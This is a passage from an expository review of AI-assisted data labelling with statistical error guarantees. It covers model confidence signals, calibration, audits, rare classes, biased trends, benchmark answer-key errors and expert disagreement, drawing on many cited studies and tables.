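For mathematics, the agreement between repeated answers can be a much better score than the one based on the least certain passages. Huang and colleagues compared the two on MATH-L5 with a target of 2.5%. Using agreement, their method kept 95% of correct answers for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, up from 27%, and 100% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, up from 69%.

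Repeated sampling also changes the labels, because the most common answer replaces a single one. This lowered the reasoning model's error from 4.3% to 0.8%, well under the target, so keeping every answer was safe and the score wasn't needed. The other model's error fell only from 8.9% to 6.2%. Dropping answers based on the agreement between samples then lowered it to 2.5%. Uninformative scores could not have achieved this, however many answers the method dropped, so agreement did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. About half of the dropped answers were wrong.

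Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three scores on the same factual and mathematical questions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The scores were the model's stated confidence, the agreement between ten sampled answers, and the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it begins to answer. They trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree. The last column of the table follows from the published resolution and the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

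| Score | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 16% |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 25% |
| Agreement between answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 31% |

A group that chose the score with the lowest calibration error would pick stated confidence, the worst of the three for labelling. Its calibration error was low because, after rescaling, it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, much like the constant 88% in the example.

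The model's stated confidence also depended on how it was asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and through a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but it chose to pass in 27% of those. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would never pass.

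These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same ceiling in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The paper reports an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state the confidence that repeated sampling would have given, without the extra computation. The planned experiment had a negative result, and the method worked only after a change made afterwards.

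Sampling is rarely too expensive for labelling. At the price that Donhauser and colleagues estimated for an open model, ten labels for a sentence cost at most 2.5 cents, far less than crowd labels. The group doing the labelling could also compare labels from several models. Nakamura and colleagues found that disagreement between models is a useful sign that a text is ambiguous, and they propose sending such texts to people.

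### What newer models report about themselves

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, an exam that combines text and images. The models' accuracies ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%, and all eight, including GPT-5.5, were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5's average stated confidence was 10.1 points higher than its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.108. The largest gap was 59.6 points.

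Because of gaps like these, the stated confidence can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct, but it may still rank answers well. Choi and colleagues tested this indirectly, by using confidence to plan an audit. GPT-5.5 answered 8,000 questions from the text-only exam MMLU-Pro with 80.54% accuracy, and they tried to estimate that accuracy by checking only 200 answers. They divided the answers into strata by stated confidence, drew a random sample from each stratum, and weighted each stratum's result by its size. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the strata only determine where the sample comes from.

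The table shows the typical error over 5,000 repetitions. The row for a plain random sample comes from the binomial formula. The last column gives the size of a plain random sample that would be equally precise.

| How the 200 checks were divided | Typical error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the strata | 4.56 points | 73 |
| Plain random sample, no strata | 2.76 points | 200 |
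| In proportion to the size of each stratum | 2.46 points | 252 |
| Ideal division, using the true accuracies | 2.41 points | 263 |

Most of the improvement the paper emphasises, from 4.56 to 2.46 points, comes from avoiding a bad design. GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers a similar level of confidence, so dividing the checks equally among the strata put too many on the few answers in the other strata. Using the strata helped about as much as adding 52 checks to a plain random sample. This implies GPT-5.5's stated confidence, grouped into these strata, explains about 21% of the variation in correctness.

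An alternative is to have another model check the answers. When GPT-5.5 checked other models' answers on MMMU-Pro, it accepted 84% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Using these accept-or-reject verdicts as a two-level uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.72.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst, scored 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), although high effort brought no further gain.

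A good Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 means its confidence explained at least 28% of the variation in correctness. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105 with an accuracy of only 70.5%, so by the same calculation the volunteer's confidence explained at least half of the variation. Flash-Lite's score shows severe overconfidence, but we can't tell from it how well the model's confidence ranks answers.

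These results may overstate how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors in labelling tasks. A quarter of the questions in *ConfidenceBench* ask for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can recognise such a question and state 25% confidence, but few news articles are so obviously hard to classify. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), language models rated scientific papers and stated their confidence. When they saw only abstracts, their confidence varied but did not meaningfully predict how close their ratings were to human reviewers' scores. Judging an article's political leaning is probably more like rating a paper than answering an exam question.

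### Training models to state better confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers rewards a model for being right and ignores its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.40 if the model states 100%, and 0.24, the lowest possible, if it states 60%. In general, the model does best by stating the true probability $p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. The reward is therefore still highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. The paper proves that a model that maximises this reward is both accurate and well calibrated. In its experiments, calibration was much better with little or no loss of accuracy, including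 on kinds of questions outside the training data.

The penalty also encourages discrimination. If half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance, a confidence of 60% on every answer gives an average penalty of 0.24. Matching the confidence to each answer's chance of being right reduces the average to 0.15.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by having the model report confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer. Such training can lower calibration error, but that alone does little for a labelling group, because simply rescaling the old scores could achieve much of the same reduction without saving any expert labels. The training helps the group only if more of the wrong labels fall above the uncertainty threshold under the new scores.

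## Whether a small average error is good enough

The PAC guarantee limits how many labels are wrong but not where the errors occur. Candès and colleagues want the finished dataset to suit any later use, but some uses fail because of a few dozen wrong labels, while others can tolerate a few hundred.

### Rare classes

Suppose a website wants to label 10,000 posts as harmful or harmless, and 100 of them are harmful. A model that calls every post harmless is wrong about 1% of them. With a 5% target and 500 draws, the audit would find about five mistakes. The exact binomial bound allows 16, so the model would label everything. The expert would correct the mistakes found in the audit, but roughly 95 harmful posts would still be labelled harmless, so the labels would be valid PAC labels but useless to a moderator.

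The website could instead use a loss that counts only missed harmful posts. If it is willing to miss 10 of the 100, its target error is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Giving each missed post a loss of 50 and keeping the 5% target is equivalent. Either way, the smallest useful audit grows from 59 draws to 2,995, because a random sample contains so few harmful posts. The website also needs to know roughly how many harmful posts there are to convert "miss at most a tenth" into a number.

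The error limit has to apply to the posts that really are harmful. A limit for each predicted label wouldn't help, because 99% of the posts the model calls harmless are harmless, so that group easily meets a 5% limit. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies classifiers that can decline to answer and must meet a separate error limit for each true class.

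### Separate guarantees for each group

When the groups are known in advance, as with news outlets or exam subjects, the user can set a separate guarantee for each one. With only a 5% target for the whole dataset, a group that makes up a tenth of the data could have an error rate of 50% and the target could still be met.

Huang and colleagues saw a milder case of this with Conformal Labeling. The error among the labels kept from Qwen3-32B on MMLU was within the 10% target overall, but it exceeded the target on machine learning questions, one of the three subjects they examined. When they split the audit sample by subject and ran the method separately on each part, the error was within the target for all three.

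Each subject then needs its own expert labels. Conformal Labeling compares new labels with known mistakes, and Huang and colleagues found its results much more stable with 50 known mistakes than with 10. Qwen3-32B gets 21.4% of MMLU wrong, so finding 50 mistakes in a subject means auditing about 233 questions. Across all 57 subjects, that is about 13,300 of the roughly 14,000 test questions. Finding 10 mistakes per subject would require auditing about 2,700 questions in total.

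PAC labelling has the same difficulty. If 10,000 articles came evenly from 73 outlets, each outlet would have about 137. Certifying an error of at most 5% for one outlet takes at least 59 draws, which would cover about 48 different articles, so even a flawless model would save at most 65% of the expert labels. If each outlet had its own threshold and all 73 guarantees had to hold at once with 95% probability, a Bonferroni correction would raise the minimum for each outlet to 143 draws, more than its 137 articles. Separate guarantees are practical for a few large groups but not for dozens of small ones.

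### Research findings

Researchers often use labels to compare two groups. Suppose that 5,000 articles come from newspapers and 5,000 from websites, and 35% of each group lean left. A 5% error target allows 500 wrong labels. If all 500 are on website articles wrongly labelled left, the share of website articles labelled left rises to 45%. A standard test would then show a difference of about ten standard errors between the groups, even though their true shares are equal.

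Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, running each test once with human labels and once with the model's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the two tests disagreed about whether the difference was statistically significant, or about its direction.

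| Labels from | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column of percentages covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall risk weights the two kinds equally. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

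These percentages overstate the danger for a PAC-labelled dataset. On many of the tasks, the models made far more mistakes than a 5% target allows, and all of the models are now old. The criterion is also harsh near the significance threshold, where it treats p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 as opposite conclusions even though the evidence is almost the same. Close to that threshold, false differences appeared in nearly 70% of cases.

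The most accurate labels in the study are a better guide. In one case, F1 reached 96% but 16% of conclusions were still wrong. In another, F1 was 93% and the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. A model that gives every text the same label also has a risk of 50%, because it never reports a false difference but misses every true one. If one class was rare, the model may have done that here, which would make this another case of the moderator's problem.

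For several models and tasks, the conclusions were worse than they would have been if the F1 were the same but the mistakes were random. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which don't push the labels in any particular direction, from systematic ones, such as a model always scoring one dialect too low. Different models can also err in opposite directions. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), switching models halfway through a project may reverse the conclusion even if the analysis stays the same.

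A dishonest researcher could exploit this. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences, by choosing among the 18 models and the available prompts. An audit would exclude the worst models, but the researcher could still choose among several labelled datasets that all meet the error target.

Correcting the estimate with human labels, as in prediction-powered inference, reduced the rate of false differences to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But it also raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and AI labels. So few human labels are often not enough to confirm a small real difference.

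### A trend that human labels don't show

Until recently, most studies of toxic online conversations used Perspective, a Google comment-scoring service that closes at the end of 2026. Language models will probably replace it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested how this change would affect the common finding that discussions become more toxic as the number of replies grows. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, each already labelled by several crowd workers.

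With each reply level deeper in the thread, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

Most of the difference comes from the word "you". Haiku labelled as toxic 12% of the harmless comments that had no "you" and 51% of those that had four or more. A single crowd worker mislabelled 6% and 10%. Deep replies address another person more often, so they contain more of these false alarms. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" throughout a 5% sample, Haiku's distortion of the trend shrank by two thirds. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic made the distortion worse.

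Their paper separates the effects of random and patterned mistakes exactly. Let $T_{\text{human}}$ be the trend in the human labels and $T_{\text{AI}}$ the trend in the model's. Then

$$T_{\text{AI}} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,T_{\text{human}} + S_{\mathrm{FP}} + S_{\mathrm{TP}}$$

where TPR is the share of toxic comments the model catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The two $S$ terms measure how false alarms and correct detections vary with depth. If neither varies, both terms are zero on average, and the mistakes only shrink the trend. To create or reverse a trend, the mistakes have to follow depth.

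Labels that meet a 5% error target can still show a false trend, as a small variation on the paper's example illustrates. Suppose there are equal numbers of comments at each depth from 0 to 6, and 10% are toxic at every depth. The model correctly flags 80% of the toxic comments. It also flags no harmless comments at depth 0, 1% at depth 1, and so on up to 6% at depth 6. It then misses 2% of all comments and wrongly flags 2.7%, for a total error of 4.7%. The labelled toxicity rate rises from 8% at depth 0 to 13.4% at depth 6, although the true rate is 10% throughout.

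A much stricter target may still not be enough. Yue and Vance calculated the possible trends for a labeller that flags as many comments as the crowd and has a Cohen's kappa of 0.9. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 0.9 corresponds here to about 1.4% wrong labels. Depending on where those mistakes fell, the reported trend could range from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

That is a worst case, and real labellers did better. Haiku was wrong on about a fifth of the comments, so its reversed trend isn't evidence about a dataset with 5% error. Two smaller classifiers came closer to that level, with roughly 4% of their labels wrong. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, their labels led to a different verdict from the crowd's in 10% to 23% of cases, but never to the opposite one. Both had trained partly on labels from the same crowd workers, which probably helped. PAC labelling may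 also leave a less favourable mix of mistakes, because the expert corrects the uncertain labels and the confident mistakes remain. A model that consistently treats "you" as a sign of an attack, for example, could easily make confident mistakes.

The usual correction for a known error rate divides the trend by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). This reverses the shrinkage but also enlarges the patterned part of the error. It raised Haiku's false trend from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

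Yue and Vance instead propose Threadsafe, a certificate for the trend itself. The model scores every comment, and human raters label a small first sample. A statistical model then learns to predict the human labels from the scores and each comment's place in the thread. The raters label more comments in four rounds, mostly ones that could change the trend a lot and whose labels are hard to predict. When the trend is measured against depth in the thread, these are often comments far from the average depth. The final estimate uses the human labels, with inverse-probability weighting, to correct the predictions, which keeps it unbiased.

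In simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, the intervals were about three quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning. But the certificate covers only the trends the user asks about. Haiku also reversed the toxicity ranking of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that the human labels clearly ordered, and a certificate for the depth trend wouldn't reveal this.

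### Ranking two models

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which score each model's answers against labels. An audit cited in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in existing test sets are wrong, enough to change which model ranks first.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Judged by the true answers, model A gets 900 questions right and model B gets 890. A is right on 55 questions that B gets wrong, and B is right on 45 that A gets wrong.

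If the 20 errors in the key are random, about one falls on the 55 questions and about one on the 45, so their effects nearly cancel. Even with yes-or-no questions, where an error in the key moves a point from one model to the other, the chance that the errors put B ahead is less than 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that another AI model wrote the key, and that B tends to make the same mistakes as that model. A correctly answers all 20 questions that the key has wrong, so it loses 20 points and scores 880. B repeats six of the key's mistakes and answers the other 14 questions correctly. It gains six points and loses 14, for a score of 882, so six shared mistakes in 1,000 questions are enough to put B ahead of A.

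A one-point lead on 1,000 questions is weak evidence even if the answer key has no errors, because a new set of questions could easily reverse it by chance. Errors in the key matter more on large benchmarks, where chance has less effect but shared mistakes don't average out.

Comparing two known models requires checking the key only for questions on which their answers differ. If both give the same answer, correcting the key changes both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. In this example the models differ on at most 155 questions, so an expert who checked those would determine exactly which model scores higher on this benchmark.

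### Auditing the labels that affect a score

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to other scores with a method called ATLAS. Its main example is biodiversity credits, which companies buy to fund conservation. Landowners in Kenya record wildlife with automatic cameras, and their payment depends partly on a diversity score calculated from the species labels.

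The score is the effective number of species. If $p_s$ is the share of records that show species $s$, it equals

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_s p_s \ln p_s\Bigr)$$

Two equally common species give a score of 2. In a set of 10,000 records, 500 wrong labels are a 5% error. If all 500 are records of one species relabelled as the other, the score falls only to 1.99. If 250 records from each species are relabelled and spread evenly over ten species that aren't there, the score rises to 2.64.

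For the 33,403 Kenyan records, the original labels gave a score of 8.16, compared with 4.94 after expert checks. The sample sizes in the paper imply that about 19% of the original labels were wrong, so labels produced with a 5% error target would probably have given a score closer to 4.94.

ATLAS groups the records by their original label and, where useful, by details such as the camera. It uses the checks made so far to predict the true labels in each group. It usually picks the next record to check from a large group whose uncertain labels could change the score a lot, but it still picks some records at random. It uses each result to correct the predicted score, again with inverse-probability weighting. The betting method gives an interval that stays valid after every check, so the auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

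The first task was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. The table gives the median number of expert checks. CIFAR-10N contains photographs with labels from crowd workers, ReImageNet has corrected labels for ImageNet, and CleanCoNLL contains names in news text.

| Dataset | ATLAS, targeted checks | ATLAS, random checks | Earlier method, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
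| Kenya | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
| ReImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL | 281 | 293 | 435 |

Most of the reduction in checks on this task came from using a better interval. Choosing what to check reduced the number of checks by only 4% to 26%, since every wrong label affects the error rate equally.

Targeting helped more with scores that depend on which labels are wrong. For five such scores, including diversity and the F1 scores of benchmark datasets, it needed 36% to 71% fewer checks than random selection. Part of that reduction came from considering the score, since targeting also needed 6% to 38% fewer checks than a version that selected uncertain labels without considering it.

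ATLAS produces an interval for the score and leaves most of the labels uncorrected. Its advantage shrinks when all groups have similar errors. It also assumes the expert's answer is correct.

### Training a model on the labels

Random mistakes do little harm to a large training set. Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, most labels for any kind of article are still right, so the best rule stays the same. The difference between the classes shrinks by a factor of $1-2\eta$, and the classifier needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples to detect it equally well. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it needs about 23% more data.

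An AI labeller's mistakes are rarely random. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 articles are sarcastic pieces from the right, and the model labels all of them left but labels the rest correctly. The error is 4%, which is within the target, but a classifier trained on these labels will learn to mistake right-wing sarcasm for left-wing writing. More articles labelled by the same model would only reinforce the mistake.

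Labels with such mistakes can still be useful. Huang and colleagues retrained three classifiers, and all three improved even though between 8.9% and 9.7% of the kept labels were wrong. But the experiment measured only overall accuracy, which could hide a failure on one kind of item. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a minority of patterned training examples can change a model's behaviour, and that the effect depends on the rest of the dataset. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from them.

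### Choosing the loss to suit the use

Candès and colleagues can answer many of these examples by noting that the user chooses the loss. Their proof works for any loss that is never negative and adds up over the items, such as the number of missed harmful posts.

A user can certify several losses with one audit by computing a threshold for each loss and using the lowest. If all the losses use the same uncertainty scores, the probability that the labels violate any of the limits is still at most $\alpha$. Each loss has an ideal threshold, and the labels can violate a limit only if the chosen threshold is above the lowest of these. The threshold computed for the loss with that lowest ideal must then also be too high, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The user needs only the expert labels that the strictest requirement calls for.

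This also works for a separate limit on each outlet, if the outlets share one threshold. Sharing a threshold avoids the Bonferroni correction, but it still requires enough audited articles from every outlet, and the worst outlet determines the threshold for all of them.

For a trend, the loss can weight each wrong label by how far it could move the slope, so that the total limits the error in the slope. But this limit assumes that every mistake pushes the slope in the same direction, so it can require extremely accurate labels. In the toxicity data, 1.4% wrong labels could move the trend by up to 1.77 points per level, while the true trend was only −0.12. A researcher would need fewer than 0.1% wrong labels to be sure of the trend's direction from the error rate alone. Correcting the estimate is a far cheaper way to study one trend.

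Diversity and F1 are harder to certify this way because they aren't sums of separate losses. The effect of one wrong label depends on the other labels, so the user needs either a method designed for the score or a cautious error limit, which may be too strict to save much expert labelling.

The reply works least well for datasets published for others to use, where a guarantee for any use would be most valuable, because the makers can't choose a loss for a question nobody has asked yet. A later user can still calculate the worst case by assuming that all the permitted mistakes fall on the AI labels where they would affect the finding most. A finding that holds even then is safe as long as the dataset meets its target. This works for the overall share of left-leaning articles, which can be off by at most 5 percentage points. But in a comparison of two outlets with 137 articles each, the 500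 permitted mistakes could cover every article, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any result.

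## Whether the expert label is right

Every guarantee described so far is about agreement with the expert. If an expert takes a satirical column at face value and labels it "left", and the model correctly labels it "right", the audit counts a mistake by the model, but if the model makes the same error as the expert, the audit counts no mistake. A group that wants true labels also needs to know how often the expert is wrong.

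### What the expert's mistakes do to the error

Let $Y_i^*$ be the true label of item $i$, and let $\eta$ be the share of all items that the expert would mislabel if asked to label everything. A label in the finished dataset can be wrong only if it differs from the expert's label or if the expert's label is itself wrong:

$$\mathbf{1}\{\tilde{Y}_i \ne Y_i^*\} \le \mathbf{1}\{\tilde{Y}_i \ne Y_i\} + \mathbf{1}\{Y_i \ne Y_i^*\}$$

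When the PAC guarantee holds, the true error averaged over the dataset is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$. How close it comes to that limit depends on whether the model and the expert make the same mistakes.

Suppose the group labels 10,000 articles as left or not left, with a 5% target. The model labels 8,000 of them and the expert labels 2,000. The expert would mislabel 4% of the articles in each part, and 500 of the model's labels differ from those the expert would have given.

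| The expert's mistakes | Wrong AI labels | Wrong expert labels | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes all of them too | 820 | 80 | 9.0% |
| They are unrelated to the model's | 196 | 80 | 2.8% |
| The model is right on all of them | 180 | 80 | 2.6% |

In the first row, the model and the expert make the same 320 mistakes, so an audit by this expert could not find them. In the last row, the model appears to make 500 mistakes, but 320 of them are the expert's.

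A larger audit can't distinguish these cases, because it only narrows the margin of error around the rate of disagreement, which is the same in all three. Asking the same expert to label the articles again would catch careless mistakes, but not those that come from misunderstanding satire, because the expert would repeat them.

For yes-or-no labels and unrelated mistakes, there is a simple formula. If $c$ is the share of the dataset that the model labels correctly, and the measured error is exactly $\varepsilon$, then

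$$\text{true error} = \varepsilon + \eta(1-2c)$$

Where the model supplies the correct label, the expert's mistakes are counted as model errors, which makes the audit too strict. Everywhere else they go unnoticed. The true error therefore stays within the target as long as the model correctly labels at least half of the dataset. On political leaning, GPT-4o saved only 13.8% of the expert labels, so it correctly labelled at most 13.8% of the dataset. An expert who is wrong 4% of the time would then push the true error to at least 7.9%.

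*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023) describes the same pattern for prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true label with a chosen probability. In one experiment, the researchers took the majority vote of about 50 people as the true label of each photograph, but used labels from a single person to set the size of the sets. The sets contained the true label more often than the chosen probability required, because one person's random errors made the classifier look less accurate than it was. When the flawed labels lie closer to the model's predictions than the true labels do, the sets are too small and miss the true label too often.

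Experts' and models' labelling mistakes are probably related in most cases. Models learn from text that people wrote, and when an expert mislabels a confusing article, a model often mislabels it for the same reason.

### Errors in published answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3% of labels in popular test sets are wrong. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and had crowd workers check them, so the count leaves out errors the algorithm missed. For ImageNet, Romano quotes a rate of 6%. That is more than the 5% error target Candès and colleagues used for ImageNet, so even labels that matched ImageNet's own perfectly might have missed the target if checked against the truth.

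Exam questions have similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck questions from every subject and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer, two right answers or unclear wording. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) produced "platinum" versions of parts of fifteen benchmarks. To find errors, they ran several leading models on each question and inspected every question where a model's answer differed from the answer key.

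The hardest benchmarks have some of the highest error rates. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to test the limits of academic knowledge. In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-audit of the whole exam, passed about a quarter of the questions unchanged and left more than a quarter unresolved.

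Part of the reason is how the organisers chose the questions. They kept only those that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong key nearly always passes that filter. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 with a wrong key, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 34%. The same thing happens in an audit of a good model. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.5% of the items it labels most confidently, the expert is wrong on 4% of those items, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert is then wrong in nearly nine in ten of their disagreements on those items.

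### When experts disagree with each other

Many labels can't be corrected the way a chemistry exam can, because there is no right answer to check them against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones, but they first had to find out whether people can.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal. Each of them scored it alone, discussed it with one of the other three, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preferences against those of the two readers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

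Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers said they held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps only those preferences, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Other researchers match the label on the remaining 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter check, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

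Even these labels would make a poor reference for a PAC guarantee. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two equally reliable researchers judging independently agree 77% of the time, then each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect model would therefore match only about 87% of the labels and miss a 5% error target.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More care would prevent many of these mistakes. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. But 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Checking can't produce a correct label for those, so the group can only decide whose priorities to adopt or record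 that people differ.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. More reading time might well have removed the misreadings, but probably not the differences in priorities.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With 92 pairs, a result can be ten points off by luck, so the ranking of the models means little.

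Some of the gap between models and people arises because they judged the proposals by different rules. Each proposal answered a set question, and the researchers had instructions not to dwell on how well it did so. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched the labels on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

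Scoring the same model answers against different reference labels shows how much a result depends on the choice of expert. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests judgments of whether a research proposal is sound, scores a model's answers against labels derived from conference reviews, then against labels from experts who saw only the proposal, and then on the proposals where the two sources agree. A labelling group could do the same with part of its audit sample. If the error rate changes a lot between two qualified experts, the guarantee depends heavily on which one the group chose.

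### Labelling rules with two readings

An expert can follow the instructions and still give the wrong label when the instructions allow more than one reading. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) uses the rule "label the comment toxic or safe", which doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do.

Suppose the two readings give different labels for a share $D$ of the comments, and the labeller's answers would be the same whichever reading the group had in mind. Someone now uses those answers to label the whole dataset. On each disputed comment, the finished label can match at most one of the readings, so the errors under the two readings add up to at least $D$. Under one of them, the error is therefore at least

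$$\frac{D}{2}$$

Collecting more labels doesn't lower this minimum error. If 8% of the comments are sarcastic in this way, the worst-case error is at least 4%. Choosing between the two readings by a coin toss gives an expected error of exactly $D/2$, whichever is correct, and no method can guarantee less. If a comment has $k$ possible labels, the unavoidable error on it is $1-1/k$, which is two thirds for three labels.

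Anahtarci estimates $D$ without any human labels. A label counts as admissible if a fixed language model assigns it at least a chosen probability, and $D$ is the share of items with two or more admissible labels. If 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen comments have two or more, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit on $D$ of about 8.1% with 95% confidence, which implies a floor of about 4.1%.

However, the number describes the model and the prompt, and may be a poor guide to how people read the rule. In a test with a small Qwen model, one wording of a rule gave a floor above zero and a paraphrase gave a floor of zero. The model's admissible labels also did not match the two readings that the test supplied. The argument itself applies to any labeller, including a human expert who has only the ambiguous rule to work from.

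PAC labelling can't detect this problem. If the expert counts sarcasm as toxic and the group didn't want that, the expert's error rate $\eta$ equals $D$, and every audit by that expert repeats the mistake. The group can easily fix this by adding a sentence about sarcasm to the rule. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, clearer instructions more than doubled the agreement among PhD students on one task.

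### Experts who see the model's label first

Labelling software often shows the model's suggestion and asks a person to accept or change it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, using subjective tasks with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 labels. Workers who saw a language model's suggestion tended to adopt it, which changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident but worked no faster. Language models scored higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

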